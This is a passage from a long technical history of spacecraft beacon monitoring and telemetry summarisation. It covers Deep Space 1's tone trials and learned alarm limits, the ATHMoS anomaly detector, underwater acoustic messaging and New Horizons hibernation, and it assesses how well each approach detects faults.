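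ELMER therefore fits each bound separately. An earlier paper, *Mining Multivariate Time-Series Sensor Data to Discover Behavior Envelopes* (DeCoste, 1997), describes this as using an asymmetric cost, in which an error on one side of the data counts for more than an error on the other. The Deep Space 1 version first estimates the average, then models the size of the errors separately for training readings above and below it, so that the band can be wider on one side. It then adjusts the bounds by repeatedly fitting them to 90% of the data and testing them on the other 10%, and it keeps the widest band that any trial needed to avoid an alarm. The team trained the model on the ground and sent the finished formulas to the craft, where memory and computing power allowed only weighted sums like those above.

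DeCoste trained the battery formulas on the last 44 days of 1998. They raised no alarms on the 22 days before those, and they detected a real fault in the January 1999 data, when the charging sensor stopped following the other two. DeCoste is inconsistent about whether the reading went above or below the band. DeCoste and colleagues describe what seems to be the same event as a heater that came on unexpectedly when a manoeuvre turned the solar panels off their usual axis. Ordinary limits on those sensors would have missed it.

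One fault is weak evidence for learned limits. Before launch, the team aimed to capture at least 90% of major events with fixed limits and at least 70% with learned ones. Fault protection used only fixed limits. In flight, ELMER had room for only ten temperature sensors, and two of its three alarms during the main mission were false.

The formulas can fail in unfamiliar conditions. If A and B both rise above about 19 degrees, the low bound becomes higher than the high bound and every possible reading sets off an alarm, probably because the battery seldom or never got that warm during the 44 days of training. DeCoste listed unfamiliar conditions as the first problem to solve, since a model trained during cruise may be useless when the craft enters orbit around a planet. The software would need to recognise when conditions had changed too much for its limits to apply.

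DeCoste's second problem was how to update the limits during a mission. Without updates, a model will eventually flag normal ageing as a fault. But if it updates freely and a battery fails slowly enough, it may classify the failure as normal, because each round of training includes slightly worse data.

### Learned detection in current operations

Since 2022, the German Space Operations Center has used a learned detector called ATHMoS on two Earth-observing satellites, TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X (Helmsauer, Del Moro et al., 2025, *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations*). ATHMoS analyses more than 1,000 measurements. It runs on the ground once a day, on data the satellites have already sent.

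ATHMoS normally learns from a year of data for each measurement. It cuts the year into overlapping 90-minute windows, one starting every half hour, and summarises each window as a short list of numbers. It then compares each new window with the most similar past ones and scores how unusual it is. It raises a high-priority alarm only when neighbouring windows are unusual as well, which serves the same purpose as persistence on Deep Space 1.

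The system also deals with DeCoste's second problem by keeping one model trained on the past year, which it updates weekly, and another trained on the past month, which it updates daily. The monthly model will adapt to a slow change first, while the yearly model can still mark it as unusual. The weekly retraining also leaves out data the system has already flagged as a high-priority anomaly.

Helmsauer and colleagues report that for most continuous measurements, such as voltages and temperatures, ATHMoS found every relevant anomaly in the period they analysed. This strong result depends on which anomalies engineers knew about and thought relevant. The team's main concern is now false alarms, which are more common for measurements that take only a few values, such as on/off flags. Some false alarms come from the method itself. An early version smoothed the data in a way that distorted the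 ends of each period, which the system flagged as faults. When the team inserted artificial faults, the same smoothing spread each one over far too long a time. Other false alarms come from planned manoeuvres and maintenance, as they did on Deep Space 1, and engineers can now relabel these events as normal.

With 1,000 measurements and 48 windows a day for each, ATHMoS tests about 48,000 windows a day. If it wrongly flagged one normal window in a thousand, it would raise about 48 false alarms daily. On the ground, an engineer can dismiss a false alarm after looking at the data. On a beacon mission, each one could lead operators to book a telemetry pass, and a few such passes a month would use up much of the antenna time that the tones were meant to save.

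Learned fault detection is harder to run on board. Helmsauer and colleagues report that SESAM, an experiment by the French space agency CNES, combined two learning methods to detect faults quickly on a satellite, but that quick detection proved difficult. Their German team was developing its own real-time onboard version and planned a first test on CAPTn-1, a small satellite then due for launch in early 2026.

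Comparing such systems fairly requires data in which experts have marked the faults. Many studies have used a dataset from two NASA missions, the SMAP satellite and the Mars Science Laboratory. The European Space Agency has since published a larger dataset, with more than 3 billion data points from three satellite missions, so that developers can measure missed faults and false alarms on the same data.

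## What the vehicle keeps and sends when full contact is made

When a status tone indicates that contact is needed, or a scheduled telemetry pass begins, operators receive their first measurements in days or weeks, but they cannot get every reading taken since the last contact. If Deep Space 1's beacon software had kept every reading of its 76 measurements, at one byte a second each, it would have produced 608 bits a second. The Pluto craft planned in the mid-1990s could have sent at most 450 bits a second, so it could not have kept up with that rate even by transmitting continuously. A month of readings would fill about 200 megabytes, and an eight-hour pass from Pluto would return less than 1% of that. Sherwood and colleagues thought it impractical even to store all the readings on board between contacts.

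Deep Space 1 sent summary telemetry, a selected and condensed part of its measurements, because the team wanted everything relevant to fit into one pass of four to eight hours. Condensing the data took little computing. The code that gathered and sampled it used 222 kilobytes of memory and ran for about 30 milliseconds at a time.

### Most important data first

The craft sent its stored data in a fixed order.

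| Order | Data | Contents | When the software recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top-level summary | Number of limit crossings; history of the craft's activities and modes | When something changed |
| 2 | Episodes | Detailed data on a sensor that left its alarm limits, and on related sensors | At each limit crossing |
| 3 | Snapshots | One set of values for every channel (each separate measurement) | At regular intervals, such as every 15 minutes |
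| 4 | Data operators had asked for | Detailed readings during manoeuvres or other events of known interest | At times operators chose in advance |

With this order, operators would lose the least important data if a pass ended early. For each channel that had left its limits, the software also wrote a short record of the channel's behaviour since the last contact. On the ground, a display showed the tone changes, activities, episodes and snapshots on one timeline, and an engineer could click an item to see plots of the underlying readings.

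The transmission order relies heavily on the onboard limits. The vehicle sent data on anything that crossed a limit before the general picture of the craft, so a run of false alarms would also have been sent first. DeCoste and colleagues considered the snapshots useful only for rough comparison and for filling the gaps between episodes.

### What an episode contains

The cause of a fault often comes before a reading crosses its limit, so the software continually reduced each channel's readings to one-minute summaries and kept the recent ones. When an episode opened, it copied the summaries from as far back as operators had specified. With a setting of five minutes, the record ran from five minutes before the episode to five minutes after it. For a warm battery, the record might include the battery's current as well as its temperature.

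Each summary could replace 60 readings with five numbers: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, the rate of change (the first derivative) and how quickly that rate was changing (the second derivative). Suppose a one-minute summary of a battery's temperature has a minimum of 19 °C and a maximum of 25 °C. If the mean is 22 °C, the battery probably warmed steadily through the minute. If the mean is 19.1 °C, the sensor read 19 °C for 59 seconds and 25 °C for one, which looks more like electrical noise than heat. But an engineer couldn't tell from the summary whether the high reading came at the start or the end of the minute, which might matter when trying to match it with a switch closing elsewhere on the craft.

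### Ten samples or twenty

In flight, the episodes contained too little data, with only ten samples each, taken two minutes apart. The team had chosen the long interval so that a sensor repeatedly crossing its limit would not overflow the memory holding data waiting to be sent.

For the next version of the software, the team doubled the number of samples to 20 and cut the interval between them from two minutes to six seconds, so an episode covered about two minutes instead of about 20. Samples six seconds apart would catch a 40-second current surge six or seven times, whereas samples two minutes apart would have only a one-in-three chance of catching it. The old setting was better for slow changes, such as a battery warming over an hour, because 20 minutes of data would show more of the trend than two. The team also considered saving a reading every time a value changed, which would have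 suited both cases, but the project wanted only very minor changes to the software.

The new version let operators protect the memory by limiting how many episodes one channel could record. But a noisy sensor could reach this limit in the first few days after a contact, and a real fault on the same sensor two weeks later would then produce no episode. The record of the channel's behaviour since the last contact might still show that something had happened, but engineers would lack the detailed readings needed to work out what.

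### A 40-second surge that leaves no trace

Both settings apply only after a reading has left its limits. In this made-up example, the reading stays within them. A power line on the craft normally carries 3 amps and has an upper limit of 6. At 10:04 a mechanism begins to stick, and the current rises to 5 amps for 40 seconds.

The software takes about 40 readings during the surge. None crosses the limit, so it opens no episode and leaves the tone at "all is well". The snapshots it takes at 10:00 and 10:15 both record 3 amps, so operators see a flat line at the next full contact.

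Snapshots on Deep Space 1 also included condensed values, such as a recent high and low. If these cover only the last minute, like the summaries in an episode, they show the surge only when part of it falls in the minute before a snapshot. A 40-second surge at a random time has a 100-in-900 chance of being caught, so the snapshots would miss eight out of nine such surges.

A surge that happened every day could still go unnoticed. If it came at random times, about three of the 30 in a month would appear among the 2,880 snapshots, and an engineer might take them for noise. If a stored command moved the mechanism at 10:04 every day, none would appear, because the snapshots would be taken at the same times relative to the surge each day. If the mechanism was getting worse and the surge grew by 0.1 amps a day, the software would open its first episode on about the eleventh day after the first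 surge, whereas an engineer with the full data could have seen the trend within a few days.

The snapshots would show this surge, without getting larger, if the highs and lows in each one covered the whole 15 minutes since the previous one. The 10:15 snapshot would then include a high of 5 amps. Keeping one high and one low per channel for the whole time between contacts would take 152 bytes for all 76 channels. Deep Space 1's beacon software kept no extremes for sensors that stayed within their limits, but DeCoste and colleagues thought that missions relying on summaries might need them.

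Recorded highs and lows can still miss a fault that stays within the channel's ordinary range. If the line regularly carries 5 amps when a heater is on, a surge to 5 amps with the heater off leaves the recorded high unchanged. To spot the fault, an engineer would need to compare the current with the heater's state at that moment, and the summary no longer contains both.

### A fuller record on board

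Before launch, the Deep Space 1 team set a target that summaries should be enough to decide on a corrective action at least 75% of the time. In the remaining cases, engineers would need more than the summaries. The planned Europa and Pluto missions, which were to send home only about 5% of their engineering data, would have had the same problem for years.

DeCoste and colleagues proposed that future craft also keep a long-term archive on board. Other onboard software could use it, and operators could download parts of it when they needed to know more about the past. They expected to store only a selection of the data, but memory has since become much cheaper, and a month of one-second readings from 76 sensors would now fit many times over on a cheap memory card.

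Suppose the power line in the example fails and the craft has kept every reading. Downloading a month of data for that one channel at 450 bits a second would take nearly 13 hours. Operators could instead ask for the highest reading in each minute, which would take 13 minutes to send. After noticing the surges at 10:04, they could ask for every reading from the two minutes around each surge, which would take about another minute. At New Horizons' current distance, each round of questions would add nearly 18 hours of signal travel time, but engineers would have a complete record of the surges.

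An archive is therefore very useful for explaining a fault that operators already know about, but much less useful for finding one, because operators have no reason to request the archived data when the tone means "all is well" and the snapshots show no change. Operators could make routine spot checks, but these use the same scarce antenna time as any other telemetry.

An archive also needs good search tools. Deep Space 1's team built its own database for the summaries received on the ground, but the database couldn't even list every episode on a given channel.

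### Thirty-two bytes by sound

Underwater vehicles are also limited in how much data they can send. Radio waves fade within a short distance in seawater, so a vehicle in the deep ocean usually communicates with its ship by sound. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Micro-Modem Software Interface Guide* (2013) describes a widely used acoustic modem whose slowest setting sends a 32-byte packet at 80 bits a second, which takes about 3.5 seconds. If the receiver is 2.25 kilometres away and confirms receipt, the exchange takes about 7.5 seconds, including 3 seconds for sound to travel there and back. The fastest setting sends up to 2,048 bytes in a packet, at about 5,400 bits a second.

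*A Compact Control Language for AUV acoustic communication* (Stokey, Freitag and Grund, 2005) describes a shared set of messages designed for small packets, including commands and sensor reports for REMUS, an underwater vehicle from Woods Hole. Almost all the messages fit into 32 bytes. The layout of each message is fixed in advance at both ends, so one byte is enough to identify its type, which leaves 31 bytes for data. One type holds three complete seabed measurements, each with its position, the vehicle's depth and its height above the bottom.

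Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *AUV Communications*, a student worksheet, gives a full layout for a status packet that a vehicle sends to its ship.

| Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Code for the type of message | 1 |
| Position, heading, depth and height above the seabed | 11 |
| Current goal, with its position and depth | 10 |
| Travel times of sound signals, used for navigation | 5 |
| Science data | 5 |

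Navigation takes up 26 of the 32 bytes. This layout has no field for battery charge or faults, though other messages can be designed to carry them. A watcher on the ship could still notice some faults from the vehicle's movements, for instance if it stopped heading for its goal or sank below its planned depth. A battery losing charge too quickly would not be noticeable until it affected the vehicle's motion.

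Deep Space 1's status tone sent only its software's conclusion about the spacecraft's health, in two bits. An underwater vehicle's status packet contains the readings themselves, in 256 bits, and people on the ship judge the vehicle's health from them. The ship can receive these packets many times an hour, so losing one matters little. The Woods Hole guide recommends asking for confirmation of important messages, except for routine health reports.

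### Coarse data first, detail on request

A newer system uses an underwater vehicle's memory as the kind of archive that DeCoste and colleagues had in mind, but for science data. *CoExploration for Adaptive AUV Survey*, by Lindzey, Jakuba and colleagues, describes a 2022 test of the system on NUI, a vehicle that can work alone or under a pilot's control through a hair-thin optical fibre. The vehicle gives priority to status messages and fills the remaining space in each packet with maps and photographs.

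NUI maps the seabed by sonar and stores the map at several levels of detail. It first sends a version with 16-metre cells, then versions with 8-, 4-, 2- and 1-metre cells. Operators can mark an area and ask for more detail. The request lists the map pieces the ship already has and when it received them, so the vehicle sends only what is missing or has changed. It handles photographs in the same way. A first frame of 214 bytes gives a very rough picture, and further frames sharpen it until the ship has the whole image, about 21,000 bytes in the published example.

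On one dive, the team looked for two sunken cars. The map that arrived during the survey was too patchy to show them, partly because the ship was far off to one side. Pilots steering NUI through the fibre found one car. NUI then moved closer to the ship, where the sound link was better, and sent the full map. The cars did not show with map cells larger than 2 metres and were easy to recognise only at 1 metre. Operators sent NUI to photograph the second site and asked for the picture taken when it should have been over the car. They saw something in one corner, so they asked for earlier pictures until they found the car.

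The coarse map hid the cars much as 15-minute snapshots hide a 40-second surge, but here the vehicle still had the detail and operators could get it. They knew beforehand that two cars were down there. Otherwise, a flat-looking map at 4 metres would have given them little reason to ask for the finer one. Requests can also fail. One photograph never reached the ship, and the team suspected that a software bug had dropped part of it from an overfull queue.

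### Two designs from 2026

Recent plans for much larger systems also include event-triggered summaries. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, outlines a one-megawatt cluster of computers in Earth orbit, with about 100,000 measurement channels that would produce 35 to 690 gigabytes of health data a day. The cluster would keep the data on board for a limited time and send down health summaries, selected statistics and excerpts from around unusual events.

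The trigger is hard to set at this scale because checking 100,000 channels every second means 8.64 billion checks a day. To hold chance alarms to one every ten days, each threshold would have to lie about 6.8 standard deviations from the normal value. Turyshev warns that such strict thresholds can make slowly developing faults hard to detect, and the system would not save excerpts of the faults it missed. The proposed remedy is to combine several kinds of evidence, including how long a deviation lasts, how fast a value is changing and the behavior of similar units elsewhere in the cluster.

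If the cluster deleted readings after 30 days and engineers took 60 days to notice a failing pump, the data from the start of the failure would be gone. Thirty days of data would take between 1 and 21 terabytes, which is no longer an unusual amount to carry.

A balloon that flew over Antarctica from December 2025 to January 2026 stored far more, recording 55 terabytes in 23 days. *The design and flight of the Payload for Ultrahigh Energy Observations (PUEO)* (Abarr, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes its instrument, which listens for the short radio pulses produced when neutrinos, nearly undetectable particles, strike the ice. For most of the flight, its regular links were a satellite relay at 6 kilobits a second, which would have taken more than 2,000 years to send all the data, and a slower link limited to 248 bytes every 30 seconds. An occasional Starlink connection was much faster,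 but the team paused data-taking while using it to protect the instrument's electronics.

Software on board therefore ranked each recorded event. A neutrino should produce a sharp pulse from below the horizon, so an event ranked highest if it came from there and 30% of its power arrived in less than a tenth of its duration. Higher-ranked events were more likely to be sent, but the software also sent samples of every class, including events it had ranked as noise, so that the team could analyse the results even if it never recovered the balloon's drives. The samples would also give people on the ground a chance to notice if the software was ranking real signals as noise.

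A beacon mission could likewise send randomly chosen stretches of ordinary readings to check the onboard limits against data that the limits had not selected. Such samples can reveal common mistakes but often miss rare events. Twenty random ten-minute stretches of all 76 Deep Space 1 channels would take over half of an eight-hour pass from Pluto to send, and would have only about a one-in-seven chance of catching any part of a 40-second surge that happened once a day for a month.

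PUEO's team recovered the drives with the data intact. The balloon had two cameras that worked out its orientation from the stars, and the team downloaded only a small share of their pictures during the flight. After power interruptions early in the flight, the team kept the cameras off for most of the remaining time as a precaution, partly because it was not clear that they were saving anything usable. Software could later work out the orientation from a significant fraction of the recovered pictures.

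## The Deep Space 1 trials of 1999 and 2000

Deep Space 1's primary mission, from October 1998 to September 1999, tested 12 new technologies. The beacon team signed an agreement with the project on what its trial should show. The team's final report, by DeCoste and colleagues, is number 2 in JPL's *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Reports* (JPL Publication 00-10, October 2000). It shows that the main parts of the system worked in flight, but it gives measured results for hardly any of the agreed targets.

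| Target | What the final report gives |
|---|---|
| Detect at least 95% of tones | A list of tests and their results, but no detection rate |
| Choose the right tone in at least 95% of urgent conditions | No measurement; the software for sending "urgent" never ran |
| Capture at least 90% of major events in the summaries with fixed limits, and 70% with learned ones | Examples, but no capture rate |
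| Deliver each message within an hour | Messages went out by e-mail; no delivery times |
| Display summaries within two hours of their arrival | No timings; staff processed the data the next morning |
| Cut the cost of routine operations by at least 25% | An estimate of antenna costs only |

The technology was nonetheless rated fully validated in July 1999. The rating was based on a score for completed experiments, each with its own pass condition. Onboard tone selection, for example, earned a tenth of the total score if an out-of-limits reading set a tone and the team could reset it and update the settings. The condition did not cover how often the software chose the right tone.

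The team could hardly have confirmed 95% accuracy from real emergencies, because to be reasonably sure of it they would have needed the right tone in about 59 emergencies in a row. Simulated faults would have been a practical substitute, and another experiment on the same craft used them. Rayman, Varghese and colleagues (2000), in *Results from the Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Mission*, describe a test of the "remote agent", a program that planned and carried out the craft's activities. Its team injected four simulated faults, and the program responded correctly to each. The beacon team reports no equivalent test in flight.

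### Sending and detecting the tones

DeCoste and colleagues list tests on 12 dates between 6 January and 27 April 1999. An experimental 34-metre antenna at Goldstone received the signals and passed them to a detector at JPL. In the first test, commands from the ground, rather than the beacon software, made the transmitter send the four tones one after another, and the detector found all four in the right order.

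For the calibration passes that followed, the team stored a series of tones on the craft and did not tell the staff at the detector which ones to expect. This was sensible because the staff were correcting the receiver's frequency by hand, and someone who knew the expected tone could have steered the search towards it.

On 26 February the team checked the onboard software separately, setting each tone by command and reading the setting back in ordinary telemetry. On 13, 20 and 27 April, the spacecraft transmitted whichever tone its software had selected. The engineer on the ground again did not know the tone in advance, and e-mailed the result to the rest of the team.

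Only those three tests ran the whole chain, from the onboard software to a person's inbox. Each time, the tone was 25 kilohertz, meaning "interesting". DeCoste and colleagues do not explain why the software selected it. "Urgent" could not have gone through the whole chain, because the team never enabled the onboard software for sending it.

Several tests went wrong, mostly for ordinary reasons:

- On 3 March computers at the antenna failed, and high winds stopped the dish several times.
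- On 24 March the predicted frequency was off by 4.5 kilohertz and nobody had entered a correction, so the tones turned up in the wrong place.
- On 19 April a set of commands for testing the higher-frequency transmitter never reached the craft, because its navigation software was still busy. The test succeeded a week later.
- In one test the craft started transmitting before it had risen above Goldstone's horizon.

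The frequency errors matter most for later missions. The carrier was 4.4 kilohertz from its predicted frequency on 18 March and 6.9 kilohertz away by 27 April. On 13 and 20 April, staff could find the right correction only because they saw the plain carrier before the craft switched to the tone, which suppresses it. One remedy would be to send some plain carrier before every tone. The timing of the tones also exposed an error in converting the spacecraft's clock time.

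The results for faint signals were encouraging. Despite the wind on 3 March, the detector found one tone at 4.2 dB-Hz, which is 2.6 times the noise in one hertz, after 15 seconds. By the square-root rule, 1,000 seconds of listening should be enough to detect a signal about eight times weaker, which is well below the design goal of 0 dB-Hz. However, the frequency has longer to drift during a longer listening time, and the 15-second test was too short to show much of this effect. The team had meant to find the signal level at which detection fails, but the final report does not give it.

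The tests also do not establish the 95% detection rate. The list names about 27 individual tones, not counting the session on 24 March. Even if the detector found all of them, a detector that misses one tone in ten would have about a 6% chance of doing the same. A person also corrected the detector's frequency, so any rate calculated from these tests would describe detection with that help. JPL had moved the trial from an antenna equipped for automatic operation to the experimental one, and fully automatic detection was no longer part of the plan.

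### Errors and false alarms in the summaries

After JPL's late redesign of the flight software, the project postponed testing of everything non-essential until after launch. This included the beacon software, which watched the measurements and wrote the summaries. Before launch the team could check only that it did not disturb the rest of the flight software. In flight it would not start, and the team had to wait for a new version in February 1999.

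The team first switched on the software on 19 February, with limits just outside the highest and lowest values seen since launch. Several channels went out of limits almost at once. The craft stored many readings as raw sensor counts, but the team had written the limits in physical units such as degrees, so the software might have compared a limit of 30 degrees with a raw count of 140. The team turned the software off after a few hours and rewrote the limits.

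When the software ran again on 8 March, some sensors that could report only values from 0 to 255 showed negative readings. The craft's general flight software was treating these 8-bit values as signed numbers, so 128 to 255 became −128 to −1. The team could often compensate by subtracting 256 from both alarm limits, but this did not work for a sensor whose normal range included both 127 and 128. If its raw values normally ran from 100 to 150, they would appear as 100 to 127 and −128 to −106. Limits that enclosed both ranges would have to run from −128 to 127, which covers every possible reading. Such a sensor could have no working alarm until a new version of the beacon software, started on 15 June, worked around the error.

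Other problems developed more slowly. By late March, temperature sensors were crossing their lower limits only because the craft was moving away from the Sun. The June version used limits supplied by the spacecraft's engineers, but false alarms continued.

Some of these alarms came from real, brief excursions that the ground data had missed. The software caught them because it checked readings every second, far more often than readings were sent to the ground. Fault protection's own record of extremes for the same sensors confirmed the excursions. DeCoste and colleagues count these alarms as false, presumably because none pointed to a fault, but they are the trial's best evidence that onboard monitoring can detect things that engineers cannot see in ordinary telemetry.

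Turns for navigation photography caused other false alarms until the team widened its definition of a manoeuvre to include them. The engineers confirmed that the readings were abnormal but expected.

Navigation photography also caused the two false alarms from the learned limits. The team had not explained the third alarm from these limits when it wrote the final report. Three alarms, none tied to a known fault, are almost no evidence of whether learned limits would capture 70% of major events. On the ground, the team ran the learned limits on 81 days of past data from solar-panel temperature sensors. The learned limits followed the slow drift in the readings much more closely than the fixed limits did. A tighter band should catch smaller faults, but this comparison did not count faults.

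Keeping the limits up to date took more communication than the design suggested. The team revised them many times, often changing only one or two values, but each revision meant sending the whole settings file of about 15 kilobytes, which took several minutes over a slow link. Engineers also needed data from the craft to choose the new values, so a mission that plans to rely on tones probably has to start with a period of frequent telemetry.

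The Deep Space 1 flight team did not rely on the summaries to determine the spacecraft's condition and had no easy access to them during the primary mission. The software was often off for days or weeks at a time. The trial therefore could not show whether engineers with only a tone and a summary would have made the right decisions.

### Thirty antenna hours a month

The project did not use tones for its regular operations in 1999, so the team could only estimate how much tracking time they would save. It based the estimate on the schedule planned for the extended mission, which had an eight-hour telemetry pass every Monday and a four-hour pass each midweek to check on the craft. With tones, a 30-minute pass would replace each midweek check, and the project expected that it might also drop every other Monday pass.

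Over four weeks, this would cut antenna time from 48 hours to 18 and its cost from $29,198 to $10,950. Slightly more than half of the $18,248 saving, $9,733, would come from dropping two telemetry passes, which a mission can do even without tones if it accepts less telemetry. The tones would save the other $8,500 or so by shortening the midweek checks.

The estimate leaves out salaries. DeCoste and colleagues expected substantial savings from having engineers read less routine telemetry, but gave no figure. The antenna saving would come to about $474,000 over two years, while Rayman (2002), in *The Deep Space 1 Extended Mission*, puts the cost of the whole two-year extension at less than $10 million. The antenna saving was worth having but modest, and the case for a 25% cut in routine costs depended largely on the unquantified salary savings.

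### Whether a tone makes a mission safer

The team also argued that tones reduce the risk of losing a mission, with the ion engine as its main example. The engine pushes gently for months, so lost time is hard to make up, and early in the mission the craft had only a few weeks to spare. A tone sent between weekly telemetry passes would alert the team to a stopped engine sooner.

The strength of this argument depends on what the tone replaces. The table below is based on the team's prices and the assumptions that midweek contacts fall on Thursdays and that the engine is equally likely to stop at any time. Each wait is the time until the next contact.

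| Schedule | Antenna cost per four weeks | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry every Monday | $19,465 | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| Telemetry every Monday, tone every Thursday | $20,682 | 1.8 days | 4 days |
| Telemetry every Monday, four-hour check every Thursday (the plan without tones) | $29,198 | 1.8 days | 4 days |
| Telemetry every second Monday, tone every Thursday (the plan with tones) | $10,950 | 2.6 days | 7 days |
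| Telemetry every day | About $136,000 | 0.5 days | 1 day |

The claim holds up well if the alternative is weekly telemetry alone, since spending $1,217 on tones would halve the average wait. But according to Rayman and colleagues, Deep Space 1 already scheduled one or two short passes between the weekly ones during thrusting, to check that the engine was running. Compared with that schedule, a tone gives the same warning for less money but doesn't reduce risk.

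Under the schedule behind the $18,248 saving, the ground would go seven days without hearing from the craft every second week, a longer wait than under the schedule it would replace. DeCoste and colleagues describe replacing the dropped Monday passes with tone passes, but their cost table includes only the four midweek tones. Adding two more on the empty Mondays would bring the longest wait back to four days for about $600.

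Daily telemetry would have revealed a stopped engine within a day. It could also have shown a part deteriorating beforehand, which a tone would do only if an onboard limit covered it. But it would have cost about $136,000 a month, which the mission could not afford. Daily tones would have cost about $8,500 a month, less than the four midweek checks, and would have revealed a stopped engine just as quickly. On Deep Space 1, however, they would have taken power from the engine each day.

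All the waits for tones hold only if the tone changes when the engine stops. On Deep Space 1, that change required the link from standby mode to "urgent", which the team never enabled, so the trial did not test the case the risk argument depends on. The engine could also be checked easily without a tone, because thrust changes the craft's speed and therefore the frequency received on Earth. In November 2000, when the craft was almost behind the Sun, this shift was enough to confirm that the engine had been running for most of the previous two weeks.

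A week's delay also became less dangerous as the mission went on. Rayman and Varghese (2001), in *The Deep Space 1 Extended Mission*, write that the project had built enough margin into the trajectory to absorb well over a month of lost thrust.

### The star tracker fails

NASA approved the extended mission to two comets in August 1999, and the beacon team began preparing to use tones in it. On 11 November, between two tracking passes, the star tracker, which the craft used to determine which way it was facing, stopped working. Fault protection switched the tracker off and on twice, then put the craft into standby mode, pointing at the Sun and turning once an hour.

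The beacon team had listed a star tracker failure as an example in its definition of "urgent". But with the link from standby mode disabled, the craft could not automatically send the "urgent" tone, and Rayman and Varghese mention no tone in their account of the failure.

A working "urgent" tone would probably have helped only a little, bringing the news a few days sooner at most. The engine was off for a planned coast until mid-December, so the mission lost no thrust in the first weeks. The larger obstacle was a shortage of data, since engineers needed a lot of telemetry to understand the failure and had little antenna time booked. The craft had also fallen back on a small antenna, whose telemetry was too faint for the network's 34-metre dishes. The 70-metre dishes could receive it but could not yet send commands on the craft's frequency, so every two-way session required two stations.

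On 14 January 2000 the team managed to point the main antenna at Earth. As the craft turned, engineers watched its plain carrier signal grow stronger and weaker, worked out when the antenna would next face Earth, and timed a command to stop the turn. New software then let the camera replace the star tracker by following one bright star at a time. Thrusting resumed on 28 June, more than seven months after the failure, and the project had to give up visiting one of the two comets.

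### A tone for one known weakness

The extended mission eventually used tones operationally, in a much simpler form than the 1999 design. Without its star tracker, the craft could lose its guide star, and if it went too long without one, fault protection would put it into standby mode. Recovering from standby used hydrazine, which was by then scarce.

In September 2000 the team added a small program that tracked the time since the last good star sighting and acted before fault protection did. It cancelled planned turns that would have pointed the main antenna away from Earth and changed the status tone. A tone of 35 kilohertz now meant that the craft was normal, and 20 kilohertz meant that it might need help. In the 1999 trial, 35 kilohertz had meant "urgent" and 20 kilohertz "nominal".

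The tone proved useful within weeks. On 14 November 2000, when the craft appeared less than half a degree from the Sun, a station detected the tone and confirmed that the craft was still tracking its star.

The first alarm came in July 2001. On 15 July the craft turned towards a dim star, failed to lock on to it and drifted by 8 degrees before settling on another. A station detected the 20-kilohertz tone on 18 July, two days before the craft was due to turn its main antenna to Earth. Rayman credits the tone with giving the team time to prepare. Engineers estimated where the craft was pointing from the frequency shift caused by its engine, and corrected its direction during the pass on 20 July. The episode used about 0.06 kilograms of hydrazine, 1% of what was left.

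By then the project was making only two full telemetry contacts every three weeks, to save the hydrazine spent on turning. The tone therefore worked as its designers intended, giving warning in a long gap between contacts. But it was a single alarm, and the program's other actions would have protected the craft even if nobody had been listening. The program's task was also easier than that of the 1999 software. It used one timer to detect one fault that engineers already understood, whereas the earlier software was meant to assess the craft's general health from 76 measurements.

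After the craft flew past Comet Borrelly in September 2001, the project spent its last months retesting the technologies on board. Rayman (2003), in *The Successful Conclusion of the Deep Space 1 Mission*, reports new tests of eight hardware technologies but none of the beacon software. Controllers switched off the transmitter on 18 December 2001.

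## Weekly beacons from New Horizons, 2007 to 2026

New Horizons has used tones to report on the whole craft since 2007, whereas Deep Space 1 relied on a tone for little more than a year, and only to watch for one fault that its engineers already understood. NASA launched the probe on 19 January 2006, and its first operational hibernation began on 27 June 2007 and lasted two weeks. SpaceNews called New Horizons the first mission to make operational use of hibernation and the accompanying beacon mode.

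### A hibernation from start to end

The hibernation that ended in June 2026 ran entirely on stored commands. Each command has a set time, and the main computer executes it when the onboard clock reaches that time. According to NASA (2025), controllers sent the commands to enter hibernation on 23 July 2025. Confirmation that the craft had executed them reached Earth on 7 August, after travelling for 8 hours and 31 minutes. According to Bowman, a command set normally covers two to three weeks, but can cover up to a year in hibernation.

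During hibernation, New Horizons spins five times a minute about the axis of its main dish to stay steady. Its main computer, radio receivers, power distribution and temperature control stay on. Once a week the transmitter sends a tone, normally through the medium-gain antenna, a smaller dish with a wider beam. In 2008 the tone passes took place every Monday, and each used a Deep Space Network antenna for 1.5 hours.

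The drawback of a steady axis is that Earth moves. In 2008 New Horizons was about ten times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and from there Earth swung up to 6 degrees to either side of the Sun over a year. The team therefore had to wake the craft several times a year, for a week or two, to turn its antennas back towards Earth. From the craft's present distance, Earth never appears more than 1 degree from the Sun. Hersman and colleagues calculated that one adjustment a year would now be enough, using about 10 grams of propellant.

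This probably helped to make longer hibernations possible. The longest before Pluto lasted 202 days, but later ones lasted 273 days in 2022–23 and 321 days in 2025–26. The hibernation before the latest one ran from 2 October 2024 to 3 April 2025, according to Alan Stern, the mission's principal investigator (*The PI's Perspective*, 2025). New Horizons therefore spent about 80% of the 21 months to June 2026 in hibernation.

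New Horizons also runs more instruments in hibernation than it did at first, when it used only the dust counter. To find out whether two particle instruments would interfere with the dust counter or the spacecraft, the team ran all three for ten days in October 2011 and then for 80 days between January and April 2012. SpaceRef reported that they worked well together.

Stored commands also end the hibernation. For the last wake-up before Pluto, controllers loaded the commands in August 2014, and the sequence started running at 3 p.m. Eastern time on 6 December. About 90 minutes later, the craft was due to send a signal confirming that it was awake, which would take 4 hours and 25 minutes to arrive. After the 2026 wake-up, the team planned to download health and safety data first, then the recorded science data.

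Planners' preparations for hibernation include choosing the dates, calculating where the spin axis must point for the whole period, specifying what stays on, and scheduling the tones, the telemetry and the wake-up (Hamilton, Hart and colleagues, 2015, *New Horizons hibernation operations*).

### Fewer and fewer looks at the data

At first the team did not trust the tones alone, so it planned seven check-ins during the two-week hibernation of 2007. Lakdawalla (2007) reported for the Planetary Society that the Deep Space Network would listen for the tone twice a week. By November, Stern (2007) was planning weekly tones and monthly telemetry for 2008, as he wrote in *The PI's Perspective*. He called this gradual reduction in oversight a "lengthening of the leash" and said the team had planned it for years.

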